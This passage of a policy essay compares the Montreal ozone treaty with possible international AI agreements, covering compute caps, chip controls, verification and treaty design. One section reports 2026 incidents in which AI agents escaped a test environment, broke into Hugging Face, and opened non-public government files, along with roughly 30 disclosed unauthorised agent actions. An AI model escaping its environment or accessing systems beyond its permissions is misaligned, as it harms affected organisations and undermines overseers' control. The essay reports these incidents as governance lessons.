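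CFC substitutes made stricter limits cheaper to meet, while better AI safety methods mainly make looser limits less dangerous. These methods would help governments decide when to raise a cap but would do little to make them accept a lower one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) finds that safety research can still help an agreement last.

Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

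| Gan's example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Basic case | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

The exact months mean little, because they depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. But the mechanism matters for a weak start, because in this model an AI pause becomes harder to sustain over time, whereas strict ozone limits became cheaper. The model also suggests that a first agreement should slow the growth in chips, since a cap on training alone lets both countries get steadily better prepared to break it.

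The strongest counterargument is that AI may become more dangerous as it becomes more valuable. If governments come to believe that advanced AI could escape control, they will have less reason to want it, even for themselves. Restraint would then look more attractive as systems improved, just as new evidence of harm helped the ozone parties. The US and Chinese governments don't appear to believe this yet. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" while acknowledging some bad elements, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, which falls well short of saying that either should stop building it.

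Shared benefits are a more promising incentive for countries outside the AI race. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly offer members medical or scientific systems, and the offer would become more valuable as those systems improved. The United States and China would have less use for the offer because each can build its own systems.

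### Chips as trade measures

A small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and only a few suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. Barnett argues that this makes new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Such a concentrated supply chain could also allow a treaty to include something like the ozone treaty's trade bans. Scher and colleagues propose letting only members own chips that could be dangerous without supervision, so a country that stayed outside would lose its supply.

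A ban on new chip sales would be powerful leverage against most countries, which cannot make such chips themselves. But it would take longer to have an effect than cutting off CFCs, because CFC users needed regular supplies and a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. Smuggling would weaken the ban further.

China is a harder case. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, although according to VOA it allows some licensed sales, including of Nvidia's H200 processors. After the November summit, Bessent said the restrictions would continue. The ozone treaty's trade ban stopped applying to a country once it joined, which gave it a reason to join. American chip controls are meant mainly to preserve a technological lead, and China can't get them lifted by agreeing to limit AI. To turn them into an incentive, Washington would have to offer chips in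 exchange for verified restraint and accept that its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, might shrink.

Expected tightening could also backfire for AI. Barnett warns that governments that foresee a future ban may stockpile chips. A weak treaty with strict limits due in three years would give them a reason to stockpile and a deadline for doing it. The ozone treaty reduced a similar problem by basing industrial countries' limits on a year that had already passed. An AI agreement could do something similar by requiring members to declare their chips when it takes effect and counting later purchases against them.

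In the earlier membership models, the penalty needed to hold a group together grows much faster than the members' duties, which suggests another limit on tightening. The threat of losing access to chips might be enough to persuade a country to report its training runs, but not to give up a chance of military superiority.

### Losses that a later agreement can't reverse

The weak ozone treaty of 1987 allowed damage that lasted for decades, but the atmosphere slowly recovers once emissions fall. Some AI mistakes may be irreversible. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a file that anyone can copy. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control.

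Keeping a dangerous model secret doesn't fully solve the problem. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett writes that if a government said it had deleted such a model, other governments might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, so if a treaty failed to prevent the training, enforcing it would require monitoring far more places.

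Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new methods that need much less computation
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that acts autonomously

Barnett rates four other problems as reversible, including the influence of AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. He works at the institute that published the draft treaty, and these ratings are his judgement. The distinction is still useful, because delaying a decision does much less harm when the problem is reversible.

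Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and developers had already openly released the weights of many of them. Their draft would restrict only large-scale further training of these models. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies to future models, and it is strong only if some of them are much more dangerous than today's. Delay can also do permanent harm, since people may die of diseases that a better AI system would have helped to cure.

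Only part of the first agreement would need to be strict. Governments could set a mild cap on training but require independent tests before any developer releases the weights of a model above a certain size. The testing rule would be much less burdensome than a general halt and would cover one of the steps that later negotiators couldn't undo.

### What governments can verify now

Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. To find smaller ones, governments would have to search their own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police, and foreign inspectors would have to trust the result.

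Whether this is enough depends on how strict the cap is. Scher and colleagues use a standard chip, the H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, which real runs don't reach, 10,000 of these chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in nearly four months. A government could break the lower cap at a site that intelligence agencies might miss, and finish before anyone noticed. Breaking the higher cap would need a much larger site or much more time. This is an advantage of starting with a higher, more modest cap, although better algorithms gradually reduce it.

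Remote checks are less advanced, so inspectors currently need physical access to confirm what chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. Research is even harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, which might expose a large secret programme but could easily miss a small one.

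Rival powers have accepted intrusive checks before. START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty, gave American and Soviet inspectors a permanent presence at some missile plants and allowed short-notice visits elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues also describe how that cooperation broke down under a later treaty, New START. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year over Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would still respect the limits, but it became harder to confirm that they did.

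A first AI agreement could set up verification before imposing burdensome limits. Scher and colleagues' draft requires members to register their chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. In their staged plan, the United States and China would first exchange limited information about chips, next give each other notice of large training runs, and then test ways of checking how chips are used. Governments could agree to these steps without deciding how dangerous AI is.

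Reporting has risks too. A rival could use a chip register to choose targets for cyberattacks or missiles, and governments will least want to list their military data centres. If members exempt those sites, they may suspect each other of using the exemption to cheat.

### Did the 2026 incidents act as a shock?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. *Who's watching the machines?* (杨, 2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, treated the incident as a failure of governance.

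There had been other cases. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened files that weren't public. A security company's co-founder writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half affected someone outside the developer's own company. His own count is above 80, but he gives no full list and his company sells protection against such threats.

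Governments did respond:

- Australia published 18 recommendations on 10 November, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).
- American agencies issued guidance in October on preparing for incidents during training and testing.
- The United States and China agreed in September to set up their incident channel.
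- The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

None of these limits what a developer can train or release. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found major gaps in legal liability, particularly for the companies that develop the models. Trump continued to oppose international regulation. Judging by governments' actions, the incidents have led to more communication and better security advice, but not to the kind of limits that followed the discovery of the ozone hole.

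It is early to compare them, however. More than two years passed between the report of the ozone hole and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and about six between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol. Governments have had only five months since the Hugging Face attack. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. In June an American directive about two Anthropic models led the company to switch them off for everyone for 18 days, because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

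The incidents also differ from the ozone hole in ways that won't change with time. The hole returned every spring, scientists could measure it, and they traced it to chemicals that governments could list and ban. The AI incidents did limited damage, and Australia's review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Some resulted from mistakes that developers can correct, such as leaving test machines connected to the internet. People can reasonably conclude that companies need better security without wanting a limit on AI itself.

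The incidents most clearly exposed slow reporting. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one in May, according to TechRadar. A duty to report serious incidents within a few days would fix that specific fault with little added burden, much as the IAEA's reforms after Iraq fixed the faults exposed there. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could carry such reports. Such a duty is the most plausible way for the 2026 incidents to lead to stricter rules soon.

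### Three first agreements and a failed second round

A first agreement has to work even if the next negotiation fails, since disputes over Taiwan, trade or chips could end talks between the United States and China at any time. The table compares three possible designs four years after they take effect, assuming that the parties have agreed on nothing further, efficiency improves threefold each year, and nobody withdraws.

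| First agreement | Cap after four years | What the cap then permits, in today's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak with review: a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Weak with automatic steps: 10²⁶, falling to a third each year | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Strict with relaxation conditions: 10²⁴ until members meet an agreed test | 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |

If an agreement relies on review alone, a failed review helps whichever government wants fewer restrictions, because the cap loosens without anyone proposing it. Automatic tightening reverses this advantage, as the scheduled cut in the 1987 ozone treaty did. A government that dislikes the next step must either persuade the others to cancel it or leave the agreement.

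The strict cap starts 100 times lower than the weak one, but after four years it permits almost as much as the weak one did on its first day. It stays strict only if the agreement also slows research or lowers the cap. Scher and colleagues value the American and Chinese vetoes in their draft because they prevent either country from weakening the treaty alone. But if research restrictions fail, either country can also veto the reductions needed to keep the cap equally strict.

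The second design becomes stricter over time only if the cap falls faster than efficiency improves. If the weak cap fell tenfold each year, it would match the strict one after two years and reach 10²² after four. Sixteen advanced chips can complete a run of that size in about a week, so by then governments would have to monitor very small sites. Developers would also have a reason to train as much as possible before each cut.

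A weak agreement with review is the best choice if dangerous models are still many years away, or if governments don't yet know what to limit. Computation may turn out to be the wrong thing to limit, and a treaty that committed members to ever lower caps on it would then restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. A weak agreement with review also makes sense if the realistic alternative is no agreement. But it works only if governments are willing to meet often and act on what they learn, and they haven't yet shown that willingness for AI.

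Automatic steps are better if governments will accept distant limits more readily than immediate ones and can build verification before the steps become burdensome. The rate of progress must also be fairly predictable. A threefold step each year would fall far behind progress if the higher efficiency estimates are right, but would tighten the limits faster than anyone intended if the lower ones are. Governments must also expect members to stay once the steps become burdensome, even though a country can stockpile chips and leave just before a burdensome step.

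The strict agreement is best if a model that can't be recalled could cause a catastrophe before a second round of talks succeeds. Giving up some benefits now then makes sense, because governments can raise a cap later but can't undo a release. The strict agreement requires both major powers to take the danger seriously from the start and to have inspections that work almost immediately. They would also need to agree on who decides when to relax the limit and on what happens if talks fail, since under Finke's recommendation the cap could expire after five years.
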